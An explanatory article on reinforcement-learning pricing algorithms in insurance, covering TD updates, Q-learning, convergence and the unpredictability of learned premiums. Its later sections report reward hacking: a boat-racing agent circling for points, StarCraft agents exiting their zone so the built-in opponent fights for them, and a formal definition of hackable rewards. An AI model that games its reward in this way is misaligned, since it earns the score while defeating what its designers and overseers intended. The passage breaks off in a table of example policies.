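# Self-learning algorithms: unexpected behaviour and the difficulty of predicting their decisions

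## Self-learning algorithms and insurance premiums: the basic terms

A self-learning algorithm is a computer program whose decision rule changes in response to data, including data that its own earlier decisions produced. Companies use such programs to recommend videos, control robots and set prices. Programmers write the learning procedure and choose its goal, but they do not write the individual decisions and may be unable to predict them. This unpredictability causes particular trouble in insurance, because an insurer has to set a premium for each customer, justify it and often show its pricing rules to a regulator before using them.

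In a hypothetical case, a motor insurer lets a program set its renewal prices. In March the program starts to quote about 8% more to drivers in their fifties who have made no claim for several years. The code contains no rule about such drivers, and none of its developers could have said in February that the rise was coming. Whether they could have found out some other way depends on the type of program.

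### Four kinds of program

The simplest pricing program is a list of rules that people wrote, such as adding a quarter to the premium for drivers under 25 or taking off a tenth for a locked garage. *Regulating Machine Learning*, a white paper by the French insurer AXA, calls this a conventional algorithm, whose logic an engineer writes without using any data. Processing customer records later doesn't change the program. If the March rise had come from a program like this, anyone could have found the rule behind it by reading the program.

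With a formula fitted once to data, people still decide which traits of a driver count, but software estimates from past claims how much each one counts. An actuary, the specialist who calculates insurance risks, can print these estimates on a few pages, and they don't change until somebody fits the formula again. The insurer can calculate the new price for every group of drivers before it notifies any customers.

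Machine-learning models such as neural networks replace the short formula with thousands of parameters that no person set. Once training ends, the insurer usually freezes the model, so the same driver gets the same price until a newer version replaces it. New versions can come often. *Artificial intelligence in the insurance sector*, a 2019 study by the Dutch markets supervisor (AFM) and the central bank, reports that insurers retrained their models weekly or monthly, and made far less use of models that adjust themselves to outcomes or update continuously. With a frozen model, nobody could have stated the March rise from memory, but staff could have found it in February by running the new version on the customer list.

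That check is much less useful with continual learning, where the program keeps changing its pricing rule while it sells policies. The program uses each accepted or refused quote to adjust the rule, so the same driver can get different prices on Monday and Thursday even though nobody has edited the program. Running Monday's version over the customer list gives only Monday's prices, because Thursday's also depend on what customers do on Tuesday and Wednesday.

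"Self-learning" properly covers only this last kind of program. *Recital 12* of the EU's 2024 AI Act uses the word in that sense, describing self-learning capabilities as "allowing the system to change while in use". The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) add that the changed system may give different results for the same inputs, and that a system can count as AI without being able to change in this way.

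In everyday usage, people often loosely call a frozen model self-learning because it once learned from data. Actuaries do something similar. The CAS Machine Learning Working Party's *Machine Learning in Insurance* (2022), a survey for the Casualty Actuarial Society, an American professional body, says that machine-learning methods "can update/retrain themselves automatically". These methods include neural networks and decision trees, which don't retrain automatically until somebody sets up the retraining and the release of each new version.

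The loose usage is partly justified, because a frozen model that the insurer retrains every month on the results of its own prices does respond to its earlier decisions, though only once a month. If the insurer automates the retraining and releases every version unchecked, it can retrain the model every night, and the model then differs little from a continual learner. The practical difference is whether a person has time to test a fixed version and reject it. AXA leaves self-retraining algorithms out of its white paper as a needless complication, but names one extra danger, which is that outsiders could manipulate them.

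A strange price, however, is not evidence of self-learning. Some Dutch insurers charged more for car insurance when the customer's house number included a letter, such as 4A or 20C. According to *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025), the companies had probably found a correlation between these house numbers and accidents in their historical data. The rule may well have baffled customers, but an insurer needs only ordinary statistics to find such a rule and can read it before applying it.

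### Agent, state, action, reward and policy

Researchers who study programs that learn from their own decisions mostly use terms from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. These terms fit the renewal case easily, but two of them already have other meanings in insurance.

The agent is whatever makes the decisions, which here is the pricing program, not a person who sells insurance. The state is the situation in which it decides, including the driver's age, car, claims record and current premium, and perhaps what rival insurers charge. The action is the price it quotes. The reward is the number the insurer has built the program to maximise, such as profit. The policy is the rule that determines which price to quote in each situation, not the insurance contract.

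*Insurance pricing on price comparison websites via reinforcement learning* (2023) models the sale of insurance to new customers. A customer arrives with certain features, the agent quotes a price, and the customer accepts or refuses. If she accepts, the reward is her lifetime value, which is roughly what the insurer expects to earn from her for as long as she stays. Her answer depends partly on the other quotes on the website, which the agent doesn't control, so the same quote to an identical customer can be accepted one day and refused the next.

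Renewals complicate pricing because this year's price affects later years. *Customer Price Sensitivities in Competitive Automobile Insurance Markets* (2021) explains that a low first renewal offer may make the customer less likely to leave later but reduce future profit, while a high one may bring in more money but drive more customers away. A program that maximises reward over several years may therefore quote a price that looks like a mistake when judged on a single year. Anyone trying to predict its prices would have to consider all those years too.

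An insurer may want a program that prices fairly and keeps loyal customers content, but if the program is rewarded only for profit, customers' contentment counts only as far as it affects profit. The European Commission makes the same general distinction between a system's internal objectives and the purpose its provider intends. In the March case, the program may have done exactly what it was rewarded for.

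### Supervised learning and reinforcement learning

Most insurance models instead use supervised learning. The developers give the program past examples, each paired with the correct answer, and it adjusts its parameters until its own answers come close. A spam filter learns from e-mails that people have marked as spam or not spam. A claims model learns from past contracts for which the insurer knows how much each customer ultimately cost. The aim is for the model to work on cases outside the training data. Developers can test this by holding back some of the old contracts from training and comparing the model's estimates for them with the actual costs.

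Nobody can give a reinforcement learner the right answers in this way, because nobody has them. Suppose the program quotes a driver $600 and she accepts. It records the profit, but not whether she would also have paid $640. If she refuses, it has no record of whether $570 would have kept her. A learning rule uses the results of the prices the program did quote to shift its policy towards those that turned out better than expected. Günther, Semenovich and Wüthrich (2026) write in *Insurance Pricing Optimization via Off-Policy Evaluation* that insurers therefore typically have data from very few pricing rules, or only one, for any one customer.

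When the program has too little data about some prices, it can get more only by trying them, even if other prices look better at present. Researchers call this exploration. Some of the program's quotes are therefore experiments, and a customer who receives one cannot tell. An employee who looks for the reason behind that price may find only that the program had too little data about prices in that range.

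Reinforcement learning need not be continual. Günther and colleagues propose that the insurer vary its prices at random for a limited period, store the results, and use them to compare any number of candidate pricing rules before putting one into use. That rule can then stay fixed. A regulator therefore cannot tell, just from an insurer's statement that it uses reinforcement learning, whether the program is still learning.

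### How an insurer builds a premium

Actuaries' usual method of setting a price long predates self-learning algorithms. It starts with the risk premium, the expected cost of a customer's claims, which American actuaries call the pure premium. This is claim frequency (how many claims the insurer expects per car per year) multiplied by claim severity (the average cost of a claim). If ten drivers in a hundred make a claim each year and the average claim costs $8,500, the risk premium is $850.

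An insurer that charged every driver $850 would lose the safe ones to cheaper rivals and keep the dangerous ones. It therefore adjusts the premium by rating factors such as age, type of vehicle or marital status. The standard tool is the generalised linear model (GLM), which Goldburd, Khare and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized Linear Models for Insurance Rating*, describe as close to ubiquitous in risk classification. Software estimates one coefficient for each factor from past claims. In the version that insurers generally prefer, the coefficients add up to the logarithm of the expected cost. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying numbers, so the result is a base premium and a series of multipliers. The model treats variation that the chosen factors do not capture as random, so if the actuary leaves out the driver's age, its effect becomes part of the noise.

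Kelvin, in *Contributed Paper Session (CPS)*, gives a made-up motor tariff of this sort. The base premium is $850, the factor for women is 0.975 and the factor for drivers under 25 is 1.25, relative to those aged 36 to 40. Treating the base as a risk premium, a woman of 22 comes to

850 × 0.975 × 1.25 = $1,035.94.

Anyone with the table can see that her age added a quarter and her sex took off 2.5%. (An insurer in the EU could not use the second factor, since EU law forbids premiums that differ by sex.)

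A large factor can still be easy to understand. In *From GLMs to Comprehensive Insurance Pricing*, Chalk, Deacon and colleagues (2025) simulate motor insurance with a base claim frequency of 5% and a factor of 4.65 for a 17-year-old man, which makes about 23 claims a year for every hundred such drivers. A GLM can also be plainly wrong. In their example, an ordinary GLM predicts that a make of aircraft that happens to have no accidents on record will never have one. A person can at least see this error in the table and correct it. Chalk, Deacon and colleagues warn that creating rating plans "without human input and review" is as risky as it ever was.

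On top of the risk premium, the insurer adds its expenses, a loading for the risk that claims exceed the estimate, and a profit margin. If these come to $240 for the 22-year-old, her premium is about $1,276. So far, the premium reflects only the cost of insuring her and what the insurer wants to earn on any customer, not how much she would be willing to pay.

The commercial adjustment can make customers with the same risk pay different premiums. If the insurer takes off 5% for customers who compare prices and adds 5% for those who do not, two women with the same risk pay about $1,212 and $1,340. Real differences can be far wider. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a motor insurance case in which customers who were likely to shop around could get discounts of up to 90%, while others could see increases of up to 800%. In Maryland, the insurer Allstate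 asked the regulator to let it move existing customers to new prices according to an algorithm. As summarised in *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, journalists who examined the model concluded that it charged people more the more money they had and the less inclined they were to leave. Allstate had deliberately designed it that way and had included the design in a filing.

The rise in the March case most likely came from this last layer, because drivers in their fifties with clean records did not suddenly become more expensive to insure. A program could have learned from a few thousand renewals that these drivers seldom leave when the price goes up.

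### Why governments regulate premiums

The oldest reason is solvency. An insurer collects premiums before it pays claims, sometimes years before, so a price that is too low can go unnoticed until the company cannot meet its obligations. Regulators in the United States and the EU therefore require insurers to hold minimum capital in proportion to their risks, and American regulators step in when the ratio falls below set thresholds, as the CAS Machine Learning Working Party describes. A program rewarded for the number of contracts it sells would earn high rewards, for a time, by quoting prices at which the insurer loses money.

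An accurate price can still be unfair. A household in a poor neighbourhood with many burglaries may pay more for home insurance because the risk there is higher, and the poor then pay more than the rich for the same cover. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), which uses this example, accepts that insurance needs some differentiation by risk. Objections are stronger when people cannot change the trait that raises their price, and stronger still when the surcharge is unrelated to claims, as with the extra $128 for the woman who does not compare offers.

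Pricing also affects access to cover. Almost every American state requires drivers to have motor insurance, so drivers who find the price too high cannot simply go without it. In insurance, many people pay a moderate amount into a pool so that the few who suffer a loss can recover it. The more closely an insurer matches each person's price to their expected cost, the less pooling lowers the price for people with the highest expected costs, and some of them can no longer afford to join. Governments allow this matching to different degrees for different kinds of cover. Dutch motor insurers may vary their prices by risk, but the AFM notes that Dutch health insurers may not refuse anyone basic cover or charge some customers more for it than others.

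## Learning from error: how one outcome changes the next decision

A pricing program that charges drivers in their fifties 8% more may have reached that price through thousands of small corrections, each following one customer's renewal. The program stores an estimate of how much each price will earn, and after a customer responds to a price, it adjusts that estimate slightly to reflect the outcome.

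The size of each correction depends on the prediction error, which is the difference between two of the program's own estimates, one made before the customer responds and one made just after. Suppose the program estimates that a customer will bring in $300 over all the years she stays. She renews, the insurer earns $60 on this year's contract, and the program now estimates $270 from later years. Its new total is $330, so the prediction error is $30. Nobody yet knows what she will actually bring in, and if she leaves next year, the program will have raised its estimate when it should have lowered it. Because the error compares only the program's own estimates, a price that a regulator would call outrageous causes no error as long as it earns what the program predicted.

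### The temporal-difference update

Researchers call the total reward that a program can expect from a state onwards the value of that state. The basic rule for learning values is the temporal-difference update:

V(S) ← V(S) + α × [R + γ × V(S′) − V(S)]

S is the state, such as a driver of 52 with no claims and a premium of $480, and V(S) is the current estimate of its value. R is the reward that followed and S′ is the next state. The discount factor γ (gamma), usually between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so at 0.9 a dollar next year counts as 90 cents. The target is R + γ × V(S′), and the prediction error is the expression in square brackets. The step size α (alpha) sets how far the old estimate moves towards the target. An α of 0.1 moves it a tenth of the way. The arrow means the result on the right replaces the old V(S).

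*Premium control with reinforcement learning* (Palmborg and Lindskog, 2023) describes the target as a slightly better estimate than the old one, because it contains a reward the program has observed. The rest of the target, V(S′), is still an estimate, and if it is wrong, the update passes part of the error on to V(S). Researchers use the term bootstrapping for learning one estimate from another. A Monte Carlo method avoids bootstrapping by waiting until the customer leaves, which could take ten years, and then adding up everything she brought in.

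Monte Carlo methods and temporal-difference learning can give different answers from the same records. Suppose eight customers reach their second renewal. Six renew and earn the insurer $100 each, while two leave and earn it nothing. Only one of the eight came from a price comparison website, and she left. Counting only profits from the second renewal on, a Monte Carlo method values the next website customer at $0, because the only one on record brought in nothing. Temporal-difference learning, repeated over these records until its estimates settle, gives $75, the average for everyone who reached that renewal. This forecast is better if customers behave alike from that point on, wherever they came from, but worse if website customers are quicker to leave.

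In 1955, Arthur Samuel completed a program that learned to play checkers using an early form of this idea. After each move, the program adjusted its score for the earlier position towards the score it got by searching ahead from the new one. But Samuel gave it no reward for winning, so it could make its scores agree with one another without playing any better. In long sessions against itself it sometimes got worse, and Samuel had to reset its largest weight to zero.

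Richard Sutton later turned the idea into a general method, and Barto (1990) credits Sutton's 1988 work with showing that the method is useful for adaptive prediction. In 1989 Chris Watkins introduced Q-learning, which uses temporal differences to choose actions as well as to predict what will follow.

### SARSA and Q-learning

To choose a price, the program needs a separate estimate for each price in each state. Q(S, A) is its estimate of the total discounted reward from taking action A in state S and continuing from there. Two well-known rules update this estimate:

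SARSA: Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α × [R + γ × Q(S′, A′) − Q(S, A)]

Q-learning: Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α × [R + γ × max Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)]

A is the price the program charges this year, and A′ is the price it charges next year, in state S′. The term max Q(S′, a) is the highest estimate for any price a available in S′, whether or not the program charges that price. SARSA, which Rummery and Niranjan proposed in 1994, takes its name from the five items it uses: S, A, R, S′ and A′.

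SARSA is an on-policy method, which means it learns the value of the policy the program follows, including its experiments. Q-learning is off-policy because it learns about the best policy it can find while the program follows another one.

A standard demonstration uses a grid with a cliff along one side. The program has to walk from one corner to another. It loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall, which also sends it back to the start. About one move in ten is random. Q-learning learns the shortest path, right along the edge, which would be best if the random moves stopped. While they continue, the program sometimes falls off. SARSA learns a longer path away from the edge and scores better during training. In pricing, the cliff could be a premium above which many customers leave at once. Q-learning might settle just below that premium, and some of its experimental prices would then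 exceed it.

### How one renewal can change the preferred premium

Take a program that can charge drivers in a certain state $500 or $520. It estimates the long-run value of charging $500 at $40 and of charging $520 at $41, so it prefers $520. It nevertheless charges one driver $500 as an experiment, earns $25, and values the next state at $30. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, the update is:

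target = 25 + 0.9 × 30 = 52

prediction error = 52 − 40 = 12

new estimate = 40 + 0.1 × 12 = 41.2

One renewal raised the estimate for a $500 premium by $1.20, putting it above the $41 estimate for $520. The preferred premium is now $500, so the next driver in the same state will probably get a quote that is $20 lower.

This could happen because the two estimates were only $1 apart. At a step size of 0.1, any prediction error above $10 was enough to reverse their order. If the insurer had earned $22 from the driver instead of $25, the error would have been $9 and the new estimate $40.90, so the algorithm would still have preferred the $520 premium. If the estimates had been $40 and $60, reversing their order would have taken an error of more than $200. Someone who can read the estimates and the step size can therefore tell which prices are close to changing, but can't predict what the next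 customer will do.

The choice of learning rule can also change the next decision. Suppose the $30 is the estimate for the best price next year, but the program experiments again and charges a price estimated at $24. Q-learning still uses the $30, and its preferred premium changes to $500. SARSA uses the $24, which gives a target of $46.60 and a new estimate of $40.66, so its preferred premium stays at $520.

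### Exploration

Without the experiment, the estimate for $500 would have stayed at $40. A program that always charges the premium with the highest estimate will soon correct that estimate if it is too high, because it keeps recording the results. But it can leave an estimate that is too low uncorrected indefinitely, because it never charges that premium and so gets no evidence against the estimate.

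The usual remedy is an epsilon-greedy policy. The program takes the action with the highest estimate, except that with probability ε (epsilon) it picks one of the others at random, each equally likely. If there are 20 possible premiums and ε is 0.1, each of the 19 other premiums gets, on average, one quote in 190.

At that rate, an estimate that falls too low can take a long time to recover. Suppose the reward counts actual claims, and the next driver who pays $500 has an accident that costs the insurer $8,500. The reward is −$8,000, and if the next state is again worth $30, the estimate for $500 falls from $41.20 to about −$760. It would take 41 results with the earlier target of $52 to bring the estimate back above $41. At one quote in 190, that means about 7,800 quotes to drivers in the same state. A developer could avoid this by using the expected cost of claims in the reward, or by making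 the step size much smaller.

Epsilon-greedy also reacts abruptly to small changes. With only the two premiums and ε at 0.1, the update in the example raises the chance of a $500 quote from 10% to 90%. A softmax policy is smoother because it makes the probability of each action proportional to e^(Q/τ), where τ (tau), the temperature, controls how much the program experiments. At a temperature of 1, the same update raises the chance of a $500 quote from 27% to 55%. At a temperature of 0.1, the chance rises from almost nothing to 88%, so the program's behaviour changes more abruptly as it experiments less.

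Q-learning is also biased towards prices that happened to do well early on. If ten premiums are all truly worth $40 but the estimates are noisy, the highest estimate will usually be above $40. Q-learning uses this highest estimate in its target, so the overestimate spreads to earlier states. Double Q-learning reduces the bias by keeping two sets of estimates, using one to choose the best action and the other to estimate that action's value.

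### When the estimates settle

If the program keeps its estimates in a table, with one entry for each action in each state, the estimates provably converge to the correct values as long as the program keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely and the way customers and rivals behave does not change. Palmborg and Lindskog explain that, to find the best policy, SARSA must also gradually stop experimenting.

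The step sizes must shrink at the right speed too. Their sum must be infinite, so that an estimate can move any distance from a bad starting point, and the sum of their squares must be finite, so that the effect of chance dies away. A step size of 1/k on the kth visit meets both conditions, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, while 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never reaches 1.65. On the thousandth visit, a prediction error of $12 would move the estimate by only 1.2 cents.

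A constant step size of 0.1 breaks the second condition, so the estimates keep fluctuating with the latest customers. An insurer may still want a constant step size because rivals change their prices and customers change their habits, and a program whose steps have shrunk almost to nothing would hardly respond. The convergence proofs therefore don't cover a program that keeps learning at a constant rate in a changing market. Where they do apply, they show where the estimates will end up, but not which prices the program will charge before then.

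Tables also become too large. Sixty ages, 40 vehicle groups, 10 claims histories and 500 postal areas make 12 million states. With 20 possible premiums for each state, the table has 240 million entries, and an insurer with a million renewals a year would need at least 240 years to try each one once. Even the simplified model of an insurer's finances in Palmborg and Lindskog's study has about 100 million states. Learning also needs so much data that Palmborg (2023), in *Reinforcement learning in search of optimal premium rules*, used simulated experience and showed results after up to a million runs.

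### Function approximation

Large problems need function approximation, which replaces the table with a formula or a neural network. The program then stores a limited number of weights, w, and calculates each estimate q(S, A; w) from them. For SARSA the update becomes:

w ← w + α × [R + γ × q(S′, A′; w) − q(S, A; w)] × ∇q(S, A; w)

The expression in square brackets is still the prediction error. The last term, the gradient, measures how sensitive the estimate is to each weight, so the weights that affect the estimate most are adjusted most.

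Suppose the program values a $500 premium at a basic $30 for any driver, plus $10 if the driver has a clean record. A driver with a clean record renews at $500, and the prediction error is again $12. Both weights count fully towards her estimate, so each rises by $1.20, raising the estimate for drivers like her from $40 to $42.40. Drivers with a recent claim share the basic amount, so their estimate rises too, from $30 to $31.20. If the program values a $520 premium for those drivers at $31, its highest-valued premium for them changes from $520 to $500, although it has never charged any of them $500.

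This spreading of results also makes the method useful. Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon learned to play backgammon in the 1990s from at most 1.5 million games against itself, although the game has about 10²⁰ positions. It could choose good moves in positions it had never encountered because its neural network applied what it had learned from similar ones. A person can work out which other customers an update will affect when there are two weights, but when there are thousands, somebody has to run the new version on the customer list.

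The estimates may also be less accurate than those in a table, and they may never settle. Palmborg and Lindskog report that temporal-difference learning with a linear formula, which adds up weighted features as in the example, converges when it evaluates a fixed policy using data generated by that policy. However, the squared error may be up to 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest that the formula allows, which is ten times at a discount factor (γ) of 0.9 and a hundred times at 0.99. For SARSA with an epsilon-greedy policy, researchers have proved only that the weights stay within a bounded region, where they may oscillate. The preferred premium could then keep switching even if the market stayed the same.

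### When the estimates diverge

Sometimes the estimates grow without limit. Suppose a program values a household with one insured car at w and a household with two at 2w, where w is a single weight that starts at $10. A household buys its second car, and neither that step nor any later one brings a reward, so the correct value of w is zero. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target is 0.9 × $20 = $18 and the error is $18 − $10 = $8. A step size of 0.1 raises w to $10.80, which also raises the value of a two-car household to $21.60. The next household that buys a second car therefore produces a larger error, $8.64. Each such update increases w by 8%, and after a hundred of them w is about $22,000.

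The program would normally learn that two-car households bring in nothing. When it learns from such a household leaving, the update cuts w by 40%, far more than the earlier 8% increase. In on-policy learning, every household that enters the two-car state is followed by an update for what happens next. In off-policy learning, the records of what happens next may not count. For example, an insurer might evaluate a policy that never gives two-car households a discount, using data from a period when they always got one. The data then contain many purchases of second cars but no usable records of what would follow under the new policy, so no update lowers w.

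Researchers call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning the deadly triad. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) gives the same explanation in general terms: an off-policy program may not update the estimates its targets depend on often enough. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the root cause is that bootstrapping methods typically don't minimise any fixed objective. A program that fits a line to old claims reduces the line's distance from data that don't change, but a bootstrapping program changes its own targets as it learns.

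*Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) points out that Q-learning can diverge even with a linear formula, yet deep Q-networks (DQN), which combine Q-learning with a neural network, have had great practical success. DQN calculates its targets with a separate copy of the network, the target network, which changes more slowly than the main one. *Qgraph-bounded Q-learning* (2020) describes the instability of deep networks as mostly "soft divergence", in which the estimates become badly wrong but don't grow forever. An insurer may find this harder to notice, because a premium based on an estimate that is 30% too high looks much like any other.

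Other methods address the problem mathematically. *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (2024) names gradient and emphatic temporal-difference learning as the two most important solutions for estimating the value of a given policy. Switching from Q-learning to SARSA helps but does not guarantee convergence with a neural network, because on-policy training can also diverge (*Learning to Play*, 2026). One common pitfall, according to Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is assuming that convergence with tables carries over to neural networks.

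### Policy gradients and language models

SARSA and Q-learning estimate what each action is worth and derive the policy from the estimates. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, raising the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowering that of actions that turned out worse. If θ (theta) stands for the policy's parameters and π(A | S; θ) for the probability that it takes action A in state S, a basic version of the update is:

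θ ← θ + α × (result − expected result) × ∇ log π(A | S; θ)

Here the gradient gives the parameter change that makes action A more probable. Suppose a softmax policy with a separate parameter for each premium quotes $500 27% of the time and $520 the other 73%. A $500 quote then does $12 better than expected. With a step size of 0.01, the chance of quoting $500 rises to about 30%. A single renewal therefore shifts the odds slightly, and the next price is still drawn at random.

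When results take many years to arrive, the program usually has to learn before the full total is known. Palmborg and Lindskog expect that premium control would then need an actor-critic method, which combines a policy (the actor) with a value estimate (the critic). This method uses the critic's prediction error instead of the difference between the result and the expected result, so it again involves bootstrapping and some of its risks.

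Developers also train language models with reinforcement learning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the policy is the model itself, which already assigns a probability to every possible token. Bista covers two kinds of reward, one based on people's preferences and the other on automatic verifiers. For the first, people compare answers, and developers train a separate model to predict which answer people would choose. That model's score becomes the reward. A verifier checks the result directly, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or by running tests on code.

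The reward usually comes only at the end of an answer, which may be thousands of tokens long. In one common method, the model writes several answers to the same question. Training then makes the tokens in answers with above-average rewards more probable and the tokens in the others less probable. If the reward depends only on the final result, a faulty step in an answer that happened to end correctly also becomes more probable.

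Developers normally finish this training before they release the model, so a chatbot that learned through reinforcement is usually a frozen model. It may still give different answers to the same question because it draws its tokens at random.

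## What counts as unexpected behaviour

A program's behaviour is unexpected when it contradicts something a person believed about the program, for example that it would never charge careful drivers more for insurance. Behaviour can be unpredictable without being unexpected. A developer who sets a pricing program to pick a random premium for one quote in ten can't predict which driver will get it, but she won't be surprised when one does. People have argued about whether a machine can surprise its own makers ever since the first designs for a general-purpose computer.

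### Lovelace's claim and Turing's reply

In the 1840s the English mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer Charles Babbage had designed but not built, "has no pretension to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. Alan Turing answered her in 1950, while defending his view that a computer would one day pass for a person in a game of questions and answers. *Taking Turing by surprise?* (Delacroix, 2018) explains that he turned her remark into the claim that computers cannot take us by surprise. He replied that they surprised him all the time, because his own calculations of what they would do were incomplete or faulty.

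Spelled out, the argument against surprise has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A machine carries out only the instructions that people give it.
2. People know what their own instructions will produce.
3. A machine therefore cannot produce anything that its makers did not already know.

Turing's reply is a counterexample to Lovelace's conclusion, but it doesn't show which premise is wrong. Someone who agrees with Lovelace can answer that Turing calculated badly and would have known the result if he had been more careful.

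Even careful people don't fully know what will follow from the things they make. A programmer can write a few lines of code that calculate the millionth digit of pi, understand every line and make no mistakes, and still not know the digit until the program has finished.

The first premise is closer to the truth, but it covers less of a self-learning algorithm's behaviour than it seems to. The programmers behind the March price rise wrote only the learning rule, and customers supplied the results it learned from. Lovelace could fairly say that the program originated no goal of its own, but that doesn't mean anyone knew what price it would set.

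Delacroix thinks Turing dismissed Lovelace too quickly, because "surprise" has two meanings. Everyday surprises are events that people fail to anticipate, and they are unavoidable. Deeper surprises make people reconsider how they understand the world or their own place in it, and Delacroix believes computers may be able to cause these too. The March price is only an everyday surprise, but that is enough to make a driver ask for an explanation, and the insurer needs to have one.

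### Three explanations for the same price

The 8% rise could have come about in three ways, and the customer would get the same letter in each case. The program may have found a pricing rule that earns more over all the years customers stay than any rule the insurer's actuaries knew. It may have found a rule that earns a high reward but damages the business, perhaps because the reward leaves out everything after the first year. Or a developer may have mixed up two columns in the customer file.

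The best-known example of a better solution comes from the board game Go. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, played a match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Its 37th move in the second game was a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge of the board, although players learn to make this move on the third or fourth. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects recollections of the move from people at DeepMind. David Silver, who was in Seoul, said that Go players were so shocked that they suspected the operator had made a mistake. In the London office, a colleague commenting on the match stopped talking for a moment, and the people in the room spent the next hour or two unsure how the game would go.

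For an hour or two after Move 37, people who knew AlphaGo well could not tell whether the move was brilliant or a blunder. AlphaGo won, and the move is now part of strong players' knowledge of Go.

Poker players had a similar experience in 2017 with Libratus, a program that beat top professionals at no-limit Texas Hold'em. With $100 in the pot, a professional might normally bet between $25 and $100, or $150 for a bold bet. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. Strong players had long ignored such overbets because they associated them with bad players. Noam Brown, who led the work, recalled that professionals holding the second-best possible hand sat for five minutes wondering whether the program was bluffing. Every evening, his team gave the professionals a log of all the cards the program had held that day, but they still lost. Overbets have since become much more common in high-stakes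 poker.

In both games the reward matched the purpose. AlphaGo's developers wanted it to win and rewarded it for winning, so a strange move that helped it win was a good move.

Researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, using the game's score as the reward. They assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race, but the game also gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. It never finished the race, but its average score was 20% higher than that of human players. Researchers use the terms reward hacking and specification gaming for cases like this, in which a program earns a high reward without doing what its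 designers intended.

Unexpected behaviour can come from a plain programming fault, without the algorithm finding a clever strategy. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, describes such a fault in her own work. She was training a simulated cleaning robot and gave it recorded examples of good cleaning to learn from. An early version of her code kept these examples in the same store as the robot's own experience. When the store filled up, new experience overwrote the examples without warning, and the robot's cleaning got worse again. The reward had not changed, and keeping the examples in a separate store solved the problem.

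The right response to unexpected behaviour depends on its cause. If the program has found a better pricing rule, an insurer can keep it. If the code has a fault, the insurer has to correct it. If the program is reward hacking, the insurer has to change the reward or restrict what the program may do.

### Where the lines blur

Some cases fit more than one explanation. Researchers trained teams of agents to fight small battles in the computer game StarCraft II. The rewards went up, and the researchers believed the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to leave the area in which they controlled their soldiers. The simulator then gave control of the soldiers to the game's built-in opponent, which fought quite well, and the agents collected the reward.

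This was both reward hacking and a fault in the simulator. The researchers repaired the boundary. Dharna and colleagues point out that if they had penalised the agents for leaving the area instead, the same behaviour would have counted as a problem with the reward. The label therefore depends partly on which repair people choose.

A better solution can also violate a requirement that nobody wrote down. DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a program to control the magnetic coils that hold hot plasma in place inside a fusion reactor. The program kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which physicists at the centre had thought impossible. It did this by using coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. Nobody had thought to forbid this, because no engineer would have used the coils that way. The physicists agreed that it was a new control strategy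 but asked the team never to use it again, because they feared it would break the reactor. The team then removed those coils from the program's control and retrained it.

People may have good reason to refuse a solution even if it is better on average. Diplodocus, a program that plays a version of the board game Diplomacy without conversation, often risked everything on an early attack when playing Germany. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, thinks experienced players could improve their average results by copying this opening. He still won't play it, because he hates the idea of throwing away a game he would otherwise have done well in. An insurer's managers might similarly turn down a profitable pricing rule because a few very bad years could leave the company unable to pay claims.

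Whether behaviour counts as unexpected also depends on whose purpose people have in mind. When insurers' competing pricing programs arrive at high prices, they may serve the insurers' purpose at the customers' expense.

Whether an algorithm's behaviour surprises people depends on what they already know. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn set a program to search for arrangements of laboratory equipment that would produce entangled particles of light, whose properties are linked. He assumed that the equipment he had allowed could produce entanglement of at most nine dimensions, but a week later the program had found an arrangement that produced ten. Krenn and his doctoral adviser took several days to work out that the program had used a technique from a famous experiment of the early 1990s, which Krenn had never heard of. A physicist who remembered that experiment would probably have been less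 surprised, although nobody had yet connected the technique with this kind of entanglement.

Whether a behaviour counts as unexpected also depends on when it appears. M-FOS, a program that learned to play repeated games, independently found a strategy for extorting gains from an opponent. Theorists had described this strategy about a decade earlier; if the program had found it first, people would have called it a discovery.

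Calling a premium unexpected is therefore incomplete without saying who did not expect it. An actuary who has just looked at the program's estimates may see nothing odd in a price that surprises the driver and the regulator.

### A formal definition of reward hacking

Reward hacking has a definition that does not depend on anyone's surprise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two rewards, the one the developers have stated and the true one that captures what they want. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, among those the program could adopt, for which

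J_stated(π) < J_stated(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

J is the total that a policy earns on average, first under the stated reward and then under the true one. Of the two policies, the one that earns more under the stated reward earns less under the true one.

In a made-up example, an insurer wants profit over five years but rewards its program only for profit in the first year. Policy A charges moderate premiums. Policy B charges more, and many customers leave after a year or two. The table gives the average profit per customer in dollars for these and two other policies.

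| Policy | Profit in year one (stated reward) | Profit over five years (true goal) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 90 |
| B | 40 | 60 |
| C | 35 | 100 |
| D | 20 | 85 |

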